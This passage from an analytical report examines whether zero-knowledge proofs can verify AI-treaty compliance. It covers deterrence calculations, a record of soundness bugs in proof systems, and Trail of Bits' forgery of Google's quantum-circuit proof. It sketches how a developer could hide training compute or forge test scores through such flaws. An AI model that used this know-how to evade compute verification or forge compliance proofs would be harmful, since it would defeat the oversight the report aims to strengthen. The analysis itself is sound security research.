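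These formulas assume that a cheater loses its gain when it is caught, but a state that had secretly trained a stronger model would probably keep it. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who have less to fear if they can keep the money. If the cheater keeps its gain, the expected value of cheating is G − p · C, and the threshold rises to G/C, or 11% in the example. This matches Cankaya's rule that the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain. Under this rule, even certain detection does not deter cheating if the gain is larger than the penalty. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from AI might decide that it is.

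False alarms also raise the required probability of detection, because they make compliance less attractive. In Avenhaus's model, an honest state suffers a loss when the inspectorate wrongly accuses it. If that loss is 2 and the chance of a false alarm is 10%, the required probability rises from 10% to 12%.

Cankaya notes that a party has less to fear from detection if it can plausibly blame a mismatch on a malfunction. If the inspectorate can attribute only half of the violations it detects, it needs a 20% chance of detection to deter cheating as well as a 10% chance would with full attribution. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, using a procedure that always ends in a finding of error or malice.

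Sound proofs of 1,000 sampled steps easily clear all these thresholds when the violation is large and the penalty exceeds the gain. But a working exploit makes every proof pass, so cheating can then be detected only from outside the proof, such as by a whistleblower, an intelligence agency or a count of messages at a network tap. If the chance of that is below 10%, the prover can expect to gain more from cheating than it loses.

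A clean inspection record can therefore be misleading. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 chips that uses 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day from a model of 13 billion weights. If every proof passes, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. This assumes that a check always exposes a bad answer when it lands on one. More generally, if a fraction f of the answers is bad and a check exposes a bad answer with probability s, the probability of detecting anything in n checks is

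1 − (1 − f · s)^n.

For a prover with a suitable exploit, s is zero, and so is the result for any number of checks.

### What a thousand accepted proofs add

Proofs would still prevent a lot of cheating. Suppose a party wants to cheat with probability w = 0.5 and, independently, holds a working exploit with probability h = 0.05. Suppose also that detection from outside is unlikely enough for the exploit to make cheating worthwhile. Without proofs, the party cheats with a probability of 50%. With proofs, it cheats only if it both wants to and holds an exploit:

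w · h = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Requiring proofs has made cheating 20 times less likely. The inspectorate now receives 1,000 proofs, and they all pass. By Bayes' theorem, this changes the probability of cheating only if it was more likely to happen with an honest party than with a cheating one. But an honest party's proofs pass, and so do those of a cheating party with an exploit:

P(cheating, given 1,000 accepted proofs) = (0.025 × 1) / (0.025 × 1 + 0.975 × 1) = 2.5%.

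The answer would be the same with a million accepted proofs, a smaller soundness error or a larger sample, because no party in this example relies on luck.

The answer changes if some parties cheat without an exploit. If everyone who wants to cheat does so, 47.5% of parties cheat without one, and sound checks soon expose them. The remaining 52.5% consists of the 50% who are honest and the 2.5% who cheat with an exploit, so a party that has passed is cheating with a probability of 2.5/52.5, or 4.8%. Further proofs don't change that probability.

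Silence from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies is evidence of compliance, but it may be weak, because a party that judges its risks well cheats only when outsiders will probably notice nothing. If they would uncover a violation with a probability of 2% a year, the risk of detection over five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, and a party willing to accept a 10% risk would still cheat. An inspectorate that initially put the probability of cheating at 2.5% could lower it only to 2.3% after five years without an alarm.

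Nobody has measured w, the probability that a party wants to cheat, or h, the probability that it holds an exploit. Treating them as independent underestimates the risk, because a party that wants to cheat has more reason to look for exploits. If half of all parties want to cheat, and 20% of those hold an exploit compared with 1% of the rest, then 10.5% of all parties hold one. Multiplying that by w gives a 5.25% probability of cheating. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which uses the value of h among only the parties that want to cheat.

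Avenhaus reports that arms-control officials often object to the assumption that a state would break a treaty it has ratified. He answers that the only way to show that verification leads to compliance is to work out what a state would gain by cheating.

### Unreliable exploits, misjudgement and small violations

The prover does not know which steps the inspectorate will sample, so a bug that works only on some operations might leave the prover unable to answer a challenge, and a missing answer counts as a failure. If every step is false, as when a developer trains a wider model than it declared, the prover must forge answers to all 1,000 challenges. If the exploit fails on each challenge with probability r, keeping the risk of any failure below 10% requires (1 − r)^1000 > 0.9, so r must be below about 1 in 9,500.

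The party can check this in private. About 28,400 rehearsals without a failure would establish that rate with 95% confidence, by the same statistics that inspectors use for sampling. If the bug is a missing constraint, the party can rehearse without producing a proof, by testing whether the constraints accept its false values. A smaller violation can succeed with a less reliable exploit. If 1% of the steps are false, only about ten of the 1,000 challenges will land on them, so an exploit that fails 1% of the time is good enough.

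Even after rehearsal, a party cannot be certain that its exploit will work, because the inspectorate might have repaired the bug or might be running a different version of the verifier code. If the risk of detection from outside is 5%, a party with confidence c in its exploit faces a total risk of detection of 1 − 0.95c, which is below 10% only if c is above 94.7%. If half of the parties that want to cheat and hold an exploit were less confident than that, the 2.5% would fall to 1.25%. Other parties would be overconfident, and the inspectorate would catch some of them, though perhaps only after they had trained the forbidden model.

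The inequality also treats cheating as a single bet by a party that cares only about the average result. *ECO/CPO-DAG* notes that repeated dealings and risk aversion strengthen deterrence. A state that expects to need the treaty for decades has more to lose than in the example. But deterrence is weaker when the gain from cheating is worth more than the single transaction, as a lead in AI could well be.

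Another objection is that some violations are too small to matter. Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential". Sound proofs with random sampling fit this aim because the violations they miss are mostly small. An exploit may allow violations of any size, as with the missing constraint in the block counter. The practical limit would be the point at which outsiders could notice the extra chips, electricity and staff.

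Not every bug would be so useful. A fault in the circuit for division might not help a developer hide additional matrix multiplications, so h should include only exploits that support a false claim the prover would benefit from making. Which false claims would benefit the prover is also uncertain. Cankaya leaves open how large a secret training run would have to be to defeat a treaty, and whether a single run would be enough.

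### States and companies

Once a party has an exploit, deterrence depends on the penalty and on detection from outside. A company is usually easier to deter than a state in both respects. A government can fine a company, stop it from selling its product or prosecute its managers. A treaty partner has no such authority over another state. It can impose sanctions or leave the treaty, but either step would also hurt the partner, so a cheating state may expect a mild response.

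Another difference is that people can help detect cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three could be ready sooner than new hardware, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme's success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

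Cheating is much less likely to be exposed when few people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. Only a few specialists would need to know about the exploit itself, but if the compute limit is public, every engineer who knows the true size of the run can tell that the report is false.

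An engineer at a company can take this knowledge to a government that may offer protection, but one in a state programme would have to act against the government that controls the police and the courts. Companies can also pressure their staff, and Baker and colleagues cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

A domestic regulator can also demand to see the witness. If it suspects a forgery, it can send auditors to examine the weights and training logs, and the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could give them an occasion. A foreign inspectorate would probably have no such right, because the parties would have chosen zero-knowledge proofs to keep those records from it.

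All these advantages disappear in Cankaya's worst case, where the company and its government work together. The domestic regulator is then on the prover's side, and an engineer has nobody in the country to report cheating to. A treaty inspectorate should therefore trust a company's proof no more than a state's whenever the government would benefit from a forged proof.

### The false claims that would matter most

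The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues lets a developer commit, before training starts, to staying below a total number of operations, leaving out a phase such as reinforcement learning, or limiting the share of training data that a public classifier flags. The developer proves test scores later, in a proof about the finished weights. A soundness bug would do the most harm where a false claim has serious consequences and the inspectorate has little other evidence.

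A false compute total could give the cheating party a large advantage by hiding a much more capable model. But it is the easiest of these lies to notice from outside, since twice the compute takes roughly twice as many chips or twice as long. Cankaya also doubts that totals are enough to verify a treaty, because they show little about whether a party follows other rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud.

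It is harder to confirm that a training phase did not happen. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that claims about procedure lack the simple structural checks that expose a compute overrun, so they require denser sampling, which an exploit would defeat. A short phase of reinforcement learning on chips the developer already owns might look like ordinary use of the model.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes another way to show that a data centre is not training a frontier model. Its protocols test for compartmentalization, a property that, according to the paper, ordinary model use naturally has and frontier training cannot have. Such a test could provide a second line of evidence against a forged proof if it does not depend on the same proof system.

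Test scores are probably the most exposed, because a single forged proof could turn a failing score into a passing one with no additional training compute and very few accomplices. If the developer sells access to the model, the inspectorate can at least ask it dangerous questions and compare the answers with the reported score, but it can't do this if the developer keeps the model for its own use. Cankaya's sample treaty would require approval for such internal models too, and the forged score might be the only evidence of their abilities that the inspectorate receives.

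## Where soundness bugs lie and how often they are found

A prover can have an exploit only if the proof system has a bug, so an inspectorate needs some idea of how likely a bug is. The best evidence is the record of bugs found in similar systems, nearly all of them built for blockchains. People have found bugs in the constraints, the hash that produces the verifier's questions, the code that joins proofs together, and the setup before the first proof.

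### RISC Zero's missing constraint

RISC Zero is the reference zkVM for the training proofs described earlier, so its bugs are the closest precedent for a treaty. Tkachov's *Circuit Breaker* dates the discovery of one bug to 15 May 2025. Many processor instructions name three registers (small storage slots), two for the inputs and one for the result. The bug was a missing constraint that let a cheating prover use the same input twice.

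*Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) gives an example in which the processor should compute the remainder of 7 divided by 5, which is 2. An altered prover divided 7 by 7 instead, and the unmodified verifier accepted its proof that the remainder was 0.

The bug that produced the wrong remainder affected every three-register instruction, including subtraction. A program can test whether two numbers are equal by subtracting one from the other and checking for zero. If the prover can make the program subtract a number from itself instead, the test always passes. The checking program for training proofs spends much of its time comparing values with commitments, so a bug like this could defeat it if any of those comparisons used subtraction.

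RISC Zero was already in production, and auditors had examined it. Hochrainer and colleagues found the bug with a testing tool, also called Arguzz. The tool generates pairs of programs that should give the same answer, merges each pair into one program, and then alters single instructions as a cheating prover would. The developers paid a $50,000 bounty and changed 43 files to fix the bug.

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail*, lists versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 as vulnerable, which suggests that the bug arrived with version 2. The software platform GitHub supplied the record's severity score of 2.7 out of 10, or "low", so an inspectorate that monitored this public database for high scores would have missed the bug. RISC Zero's own advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), rates it as critical.

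### One transcript mistake in six systems

Even if the circuit is correct, the prover can cheat if it can see the verifier's question before committing to its answer. OtterSec found this problem in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, the programmers had left a value out of the hash that produces the questions.

A small example shows why this is fatal. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 11, and the verifier's check comes down to

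7 + 3v = 1,

where 7 and 3 depend on the question and the prover supplies v. If v goes into the hash, changing v also changes the 7 and the 3, so the prover can only guess. If v stays out, the prover can calculate the 7 and the 3 first and then solve for v. The answer is 9, because 7 + 27 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. A real field is vastly larger, but solving the equation is about as easy. Ceno's check led to a quadratic equation and Cairo-M's to a harder system, and both were still solvable. As a demonstration, OtterSec challenged readers to use the bugs to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

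Each repair took one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe a live exchange, in which the verifier has already seen every earlier message, and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In large systems, the people writing one module may assume that another module does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, which tempts developers to leave values out of the hash. As with the block counter, ordinary tests do not expose the mistake.

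The problem also occurs outside zkVMs. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* describes the same omission, discovered in June 2025, in the Solana blockchain's system for confidential payments. It could have let an attacker create tokens, and the fix was one line of code.

### Two flaws combined in SP1

A zkVM usually splits a long computation into pieces, proves each piece, and merges the results by proving that the earlier proofs are valid. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two flaws in version 3.4.0 of SP1 that together let a prover forge proofs for any guest program.

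One flaw was that SP1 tied the program's public output to the computation only through instructions that ran at the end. If the program stopped early, those instructions never ran, and the prover could fill in any output. The other flaw was in the first stage of merging, where SP1 didn't check that a run marked as complete had finished.

To exploit them, the researchers modified the prover to stop the program at the start of its main function and write in an output of their choice. They then threw away the second of the two resulting pieces and marked the first as complete. The honest verifier accepted a proof that 42 is prime and another that the prover knew the secret key to the address that received Bitcoin's first reward.

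The guest program was unchanged, so an inspectorate could have read every line of it and found nothing wrong. Later merging stages included the missing check, but the verifier code also accepted proofs from the first stage, so a cheating prover could skip the later ones.

LambdaClass notes that a guest program could also trigger the early stop itself, and its author could pass this off as a way to save proving time. If treaty partners wrote the checking program together, one of them could propose code that does this as an optimisation.

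Faults between components are also hard for automated tools to find. Wen and colleagues' testing tool missed 12 of the 37 known zkVM bugs they tried it on. Five required changing several private values at once, and the other seven involved parts specific to one system, such as SP1's merging machinery.

### The step FoomCash skipped

Some proof systems need a set-up before use. Groth16, which is popular because its proofs are very short, relies on public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Several people therefore contribute randomness in turn, and the parameters are safe if at least one of them destroys their share. This could suit a treaty, because each state could contribute and would only have to trust itself to destroy its share.

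FoomCash, a private lottery on the Ethereum and Base blockchains, went live without the last part of its set-up. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains the consequences. In simplified form, a Groth16 verifier checks that

a · b = α · β + x · γ + c · δ.

The prover supplies a, b and c, while x encodes the public claim and the Greek letters are fixed parameters. These numbers are hidden inside points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can copy, add or negate the points, but nobody can read the numbers inside them. The set-up software gives γ and δ the same placeholder value, and FoomCash skipped the step that randomises δ. With γ = δ, the last two terms become (x + c) · γ, which a forger can cancel by choosing c = −x. The forger then copies a = α and b = β from the public parameters, so both sides equal α · β for any claim, and no witness is needed.

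In February 2026, someone used this method to take 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000, from a smaller service called Veil Cash. zkSecurity considers this and the FoomCash case, which followed within days, the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*, an anonymous account, puts the amount drained from FoomCash at $2.26 million, but it was not stolen. A security firm returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee, and a researcher kept about $320,000 under FoomCash's public bounty, so the net cost was about $420,000. zkSecurity's estimate of the amount drained is lower, about $1.5 million.

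The problem was in the published parameters, so reviewing the circuits would not have revealed it. Anyone could have found it by checking whether two public values were equal. zkSecurity says the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, since auditors often don't see how a customer deploys the code.

A treaty can avoid this risk by choosing a proof system that has no secret set-up. RISC Zero's proofs don't need one, but developers sometimes wrap such proofs in Groth16 to make them shorter. Chaliasos and colleagues cite the blockchain system Polygon zkEVM as an example and note that its security then depends on the weaker of the two proof systems. Short proofs matter on a blockchain because verification there is expensive. An inspectorate could easily handle the 200-kilobyte proofs planned for training runs, so it would have little reason to add Groth16.

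### An audit covers one version

An edit can make a sound proof system unsound. StarkWare's stwo-cairo produces and checks the proofs for the blockchain Starknet, which held about $400 million in July 2026. The security firm zkSecurity audited a July 2025 version and dated its report 6 August. Engineers had also formally verified some of the circuits, using a computer to check each step of a mathematical proof that those circuits met their specification.

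In June 2026, a programmer reorganised part of the verifier code for Starknet's proof system. The change left one of the prover's values out of the hash and removed a length check that the audit had relied on. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how an automated auditor from Axiom, the company behind the zkVM OpenVM, found the bug and forged a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. Axiom reported the bug on 5 June, at most five days after it was introduced, and StarkWare soon released a fix.

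Axiom's original article said that the bug had been there since the code became public and that zkSecurity had missed it. After zkSecurity objected, Axiom checked the audited version and published a correction in August. The audit was right about the code it covered, but by June 2026 StarkWare was working with different code. The uncorrected article would have led readers to doubt the quality of the audit rather than whether it still applied to StarkWare's code.

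The risk of introducing a soundness bug adds up over many updates. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing one that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one in ten updates is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An inspectorate could avoid this risk by keeping the same version for years, but it would also keep any bug already in that version.

### The survey of 141 vulnerabilities

Individual cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. The largest collection is the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, which covers 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024. Security audits supplied 101 of them, public disclosures 16 and software projects' bug trackers 24. The survey divides them by the part of the system at fault:

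| Part of the system | Vulnerabilities | Of these, break soundness | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 | rules wrongly translated into constraints (34) |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 | wrong constraints or wrong witness values (3 each) |
| Proof-system code | 23 | 17 | unsafe verifier code (16) |
| Surrounding application | 13 | 11 | missing checks on inputs (10) |
| Total | 141 | 124 | |

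Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 were under-constrained and only one was over-constrained. Over-constrained bugs are easy to notice, and developers have probably fixed most of them before the auditors arrive, so these counts don't necessarily mean that programmers forget constraints 95 times as often as they add unnecessary ones. The proportions depend heavily on how people search. Arguzz, which looks for both kinds, found eleven bugs, of which eight affected honest provers and three broke soundness.

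Chaliasos and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their survey. Many of the reported bugs have no working exploit, so some may be harmless in practice. The survey uses only public reports and may miss bugs that are harder to detect. It also excludes the ceremonies in which several people contribute to a set-up, so it might not have counted a mistake like FoomCash's. None of the compiler bugs came from an audit, so their small number may reflect a lack of attention.

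Flaws in the mathematics of a proof system are rarer still, but they can affect every program that uses that system. Wen and colleagues report that a flaw in Zcash's original proof system, discovered in 2018, could have let an attacker create unlimited coins.

### From known bugs to unknown ones

A count of known bugs does not directly give a failure rate. The survey does not record how many systems people examined without publishing a report, how much code they read or how long they spent on it. Wen and colleagues' list of 37 bugs contains eleven in OpenVM, nine in SP1, seven in Jolt, five in RISC Zero, three in Nexus and two in Pico. It would be a mistake to choose Pico for a treaty based on these counts, because OpenVM may be worse or may just have received more attention.

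The survey does contain one useful proportion. Of the 107 audit reports it examined, 75, or 70%, described serious vulnerabilities specific to this kind of proof. That is roughly how often a system arrived at an audit with a bug that the auditors could find. To estimate how often one remained afterwards, suppose that systems arrive with μ such bugs on average, scattered at random, and that an audit finds each one with probability d. The chance that an audit finds something is then 1 − e^(−μd). Setting this equal to 75/107 gives μd = 1.21. After k independent audits and repairs, the chance that at least one bug remains is

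1 − e^(−μ(1−d)^k).

The result depends strongly on d, which nobody has measured:

| Chance that an audit finds a given bug | Bug remains after 1 audit | After 3 audits | After 5 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 70% | 26% | 7% |
| 70% | 40% | 5% | 0.4% |

These figures slightly overstate the risk to soundness, since about one in eight of the surveyed bugs did not affect it. More importantly, they are too optimistic because the calculation treats each audit as an independent chance to find any bug, whereas auditors with similar training and tools will tend to miss the same difficult ones. Many of the audits also covered applications much smaller than a zkVM.

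In November 2026, Wen and colleagues reported 14 previously unknown bugs in the latest development versions of four of the six leading zkVMs. The developers have fixed them all. In three of the systems, built by separate teams, a program could overwrite a register that must always contain zero. Not all 14 bugs allowed forgeries, and some may never have reached a finished release. Even so, anyone choosing one of the six at random for a treaty just before this search would have had a two-in-three chance of picking one with an undiscovered bug.

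The same study allows a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. The tool found 25 of the 37 known bugs, or 68%. If it also found 68% of the unknown bugs, there were about 21 of them, and about seven remain. The true number is probably higher because the known bugs are likely to be easier to find. The tool found only one of the five known bugs in RISC Zero. It also does not test the underlying cryptographic code, where OtterSec found its six bugs.

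A clean test result is limited evidence that a system has no soundness bugs. Wen and colleagues reran Arguzz on their list of 37 bugs, eleven of which it had originally found. With 120 hours for each system, it found five, so it missed at least six of the eleven.

None of this shows that the rate is falling. People have published many soundness bugs since the survey ended in 2024, but they have also searched harder, with better tools and larger rewards. Arguzz found 11 bugs in the six zkVMs in 2025, and the newer tool found 14 about a year later, but a stronger tool would find more even if the code had improved. Published figures do not allow us to measure a trend. That would require someone to search unchanged code with constant effort and record how long each discovery took.

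Blockchain experience may exaggerate the danger, because blockchain companies compete on speed and change their code constantly. LambdaClass complains that they rush complicated systems into use. Treaty partners could choose a simpler system, stop adding features and spend years reviewing it. The chance of a remaining bug might then fall to a few per cent, though the table shows how much this depends on the reviewers' skill. For an off-the-shelf zkVM in late 2026, the chance is probably above one half.

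The earlier example of a thousand accepted proofs assumed that a party had a 5% chance of holding a working exploit. If the system has a 50% chance of containing a bug, then the party has only a one-in-ten chance of finding and exploiting the bug when there is one, which looks low for a determined state.

### New circuits for floating-point arithmetic

Proofs about AI training would also need code that blockchains have never used. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs floating-point circuits for formats such as BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Existing zkVMs mostly deal with whole numbers, so engineers would have to write these circuits from scratch. There is an obvious danger that they would translate rules into constraints wrongly, which is the survey's most common cause of circuit bugs.

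Polygon zkEVM has already had the kind of bug that rounding makes likely. According to the security firm Cantina, its division code correctly required that the number being divided equal the divisor times the quotient plus the remainder. But it checked that the remainder was smaller than the number being divided, instead of smaller than the divisor. Dividing 101 by 10 gives 10 with a remainder of 1. The circuit also accepted 9 with a remainder of 11, because 9 × 10 + 11 = 101 and 11 is less than 101. Specialists built this system, and they made nearly the same mistake as the missing condition in the block counter.

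The range checks in a rounding circuit could go wrong in the same way. Even a limit that is too loose would let the prover shift each product slightly up or down, and these shifts could add up because one output of a large matrix multiplication sums thousands of products.

Lookup tables are another risk. The training design uses them for functions that are awkward to express as equations, and a table for a BF16 function needs 65,536 rows, one for each possible input. In 2025, the proof system Plonky2 had a bug in how it padded tables whose length was not a multiple of a certain number, often 26. According to Cantina, the padding could add a row that mapped 0 to 0, even if that was wrong for the function. A full BF16 table would have needed padding, since 65,536 is not a multiple of 26. The exponential of 0 is 1, but the extra row would have let a prover claim it was 0. This error would affect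 a central part of a language model's computation, because these models use exponentials to decide how much attention to pay to each word.

Testing these circuits would also be harder. Wen and colleagues derived their 60 test conditions partly from the public specification of a simple processor that handles only whole numbers, and compared results with a trusted simulator. Each AI chip would need an equally reliable description, and if the description and the circuit share an error, the tests will not catch it.

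Proofs about finished models have other gaps that a floating-point circuit cannot close. Cantina warns that a proof must also cover preprocessing, such as splitting text into tokens. Otherwise, a developer could prove a perfect score on inputs that differ from the test questions. Cantina also warns against lowering a system's security settings to make proofs faster.

Blockchain companies have paid researchers for years to attack their whole-number circuits. These companies have little use for a circuit that reproduces the rounding of a particular AI chip, so treaty partners would probably have to pay for most of the scrutiny of such a circuit.

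## A forged proof about a secret result: Google's quantum circuit, 2026

A sound proof system shows that the guest program ran correctly, but the program can still contain mistakes. In April 2026, a security researcher used such mistakes to forge a proof much like those planned for AI training. Google had made the original proof to show how much computation a secret design needed without revealing the design.

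The design was a quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover the private keys of elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin and much internet traffic. Nobody has built one yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They count logical qubits, which serve as its memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported that 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would be enough, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits.

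Google's researchers had published earlier work of this kind in full, but this time they feared that the circuits would help attackers. They also did not want to publish their estimates without support, because that could undermine public confidence in cryptocurrencies (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). A zero-knowledge proof let them support the estimates while keeping the circuits secret.

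### What the guest program checked

The proof covered one part of the algorithm, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve, which the full attack repeats 28 times. Google's team wrote a guest program for the zkVM SP1 that took the secret circuit as its private input. The program did four things:

1. It computed a hash of the circuit and published it as a commitment.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random test inputs.
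3. It simulated the circuit on each input and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong.
4. It counted the operations, the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and checked that each was within a limit the prover had chosen.

The gate count for the whole attack follows from these limits. The version with fewer qubits was limited to 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition. Table lookups add 3 × 2^16 gates to each addition, so 28 additions take about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

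The tests could not show that the circuit always works, but Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong answers. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 random tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130.

Google's team then wrapped the result in a Groth16 proof, because SP1's own proofs were not yet zero-knowledge. Even an inspectorate that can handle longer proofs might still need Groth16, or another wrapper, to keep a developer's information secret.

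On 2 April the consultant Marin Ivezic replied to Simon (2026), *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a mailing-list thread about whether anyone had reviewed the result independently. Ivezic argued that for this type of claim the proof was arguably a stronger form of verification than peer review. In *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*, Succinct, the company behind SP1, also advertised that Google could write its program in a familiar language instead of spending months on specialised circuits. But a program written in a familiar language can still contain the bugs common in that language.

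### How the gates escaped the counter

On 17 April, the security firm Trail of Bits released a proof of a seemingly better circuit, and Google's original verifier code accepted the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the firm's researcher Keegan Ryan made the proof.

Each operation in the circuit file has a number from 0 to 17 that gives its type. The guest program read the file without checking that these numbers were in range. Ryan suspects that Google's team left the check out to save time, since every extra instruction makes a zkVM proof slower to generate.

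For each operation, the program looked up its type twice, first to decide which counter to increase and then to carry out the operation. The compiler had turned each lookup into a table of memory addresses. Ryan chose a type number that pointed past the end of the counting table and into the second table. The program then jumped straight to the code that performs a Toffoli gate, without counting it.

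Ryan had to take apart the compiled program to work out this attack. The source code was not enough, because Rust does not define what happens when a type number is invalid. Treaty partners who reviewed a checking program would also have to examine the compiled version, and examine it again whenever a new compiler changed it.

Ryan still needed a circuit that added points correctly, and quantum circuits are hard to write because no gate may destroy information. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the other two are both 1:

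c ← c ⊕ (a ∧ b).

The guest program did not check that a, b and c were different qubits. If all three are the same qubit q, the gate computes q ⊕ (q ∧ q), which is always 0, so it erases q. No real Toffoli gate can do this. This let Ryan build an ordinary logic circuit and ignore the rules of quantum computing.

The forgery still took some skill. Ryan's first version used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller circuit, and he had to combine two published methods of modular division to get below Google's count. According to Trail of Bits' *PoC for breaking Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, generating the final proof took about four hours on four NVIDIA H100 chips.

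| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forged claim | Forged circuit, true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 | 8,288,880 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 | 5,980,691 |

The first three columns show the upper limits stated in the proofs. The forged circuit actually used more than twice as many Toffoli gates as either of Google's circuits, and it could not have run on a quantum computer.

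### A valid proof from a faulty program

SP1 and Groth16 worked as designed. They correctly showed that the guest program had accepted a circuit as within the stated limits. Even a second zkVM running the same program correctly would not have prevented the forgery.

The checking program for a training run could fail in the same ways. Suppose the private specification lists each layer of the model by type, and the program counts no compute for layers of a type it doesn't recognise. A developer could then keep its largest layers out of the compute total by labelling them with an invalid type. The sampled steps would still match the specification, because the specification includes those layers, and the network taps would still count the right number of steps.

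Such a bug is easy to fix, since the program only has to reject unknown types. Like the bug in the block counter, though, it would not show up in ordinary use. Finding it takes less specialised knowledge than finding a flaw in a zkVM. Ryan says the attack turns a quantum computing problem into an application security problem, and any state with a cyber force employs people who work on application security.

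A verifier would not have noticed anything wrong with the forged proof. SP1 identifies a guest program by a verification key, a short fingerprint of the compiled code. The forged proof has the same key that realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* gives for Google's first version. The keys should match, because Ryan ran Google's program unchanged and altered only the input. Trail of Bits calls the forgery "cryptographically indistinguishable" from a proof of a real improvement.

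The claimed number of Toffoli gates, zero, was alone enough to expose the forgery. Bischoff points out in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that a circuit with no Toffoli gates was obviously impossible. The other gates that act on data can only flip, copy or exchange bits, and multiplication needs more than that.

But Ryan chose zero for effect. The program publishes the limit that the prover enters, not the number it counts, so changing one setting from 0 to 2,090,000 would have produced a believable claim. Trail of Bits later built a genuine circuit with almost exactly those figures. *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* lists it at 1,169 qubits and about 2.09 million Toffoli gates. An expert who judged such a forgery by its plausibility would have had no good reason to reject it. A developer that forged a compute total would presumably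 also choose a number that fits its model.

Ryan says he found the flaws only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and instructions for generating proofs. He needed less than three weeks, although Dan Boneh, a leading cryptographer, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation had co-written the paper. A developer under a treaty would have to run the checking program, so it would already have a copy. Keeping the program from the public would therefore prevent independent researchers from examining it, but not the developer, which is the party most likely to cheat.

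### What the patch left open

Google corrected the program and proved its claims again, and Trail of Bits says the scientific results were unaffected. The flaws had only made the first proof worthless as evidence, because anyone could have forged one like it. Babbush and colleagues published the new proofs with a new verification key on 17 April. The forgery still passes verification with the old key, so anyone checking a proof has to know which key is current.

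The published hashes of the circuits changed too, because the new program hashes the circuit file directly, while the old one hashed a processed copy. Babbush and colleagues say that the circuits are the same. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the two hashes, so they have to trust Google. That hardly matters for a research result, but in a treaty the hash ties a proof to a particular training run. A developer that changed its hash after a repair would have to prove that the data behind it had not changed.

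### Provers with something to gain

Google had little reason to cheat. It made a single claim, no treaty depended on it, and its researchers expected others to test the result soon. Ryan published his forgery instead of using it. The episode shows that experts can write a faulty checking program, but it provides little evidence about how often a prover with a motive to cheat would exploit one.

A public contest gives a small example of what provers do when they want a better score. Eigen Labs used Google's verifier software to launch the contest on 30 May, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). Entrants competed to build the smallest circuit for the same task. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

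As in Google's proof, the test inputs came from a hash of the circuit. Entrants could therefore get new tests by adding pairs of operations that cancel out, and they repeated this until their slightly faulty circuit happened to pass. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes about once in 8,300 tries. The contest allowed 2^48 variations, enough for a circuit that is wrong on up to about 0.37% of inputs to pass. Of 400 accepted entries that Long and colleagues classified, 19 made no substantial change except this search for easier tests.

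The practice did little harm, because the organisers knew about it and Shor's algorithm tolerates such errors. It would be more serious if a developer could choose which of its training steps an inspectorate sampled. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prevents this with a seed that the inspectorate keeps secret.

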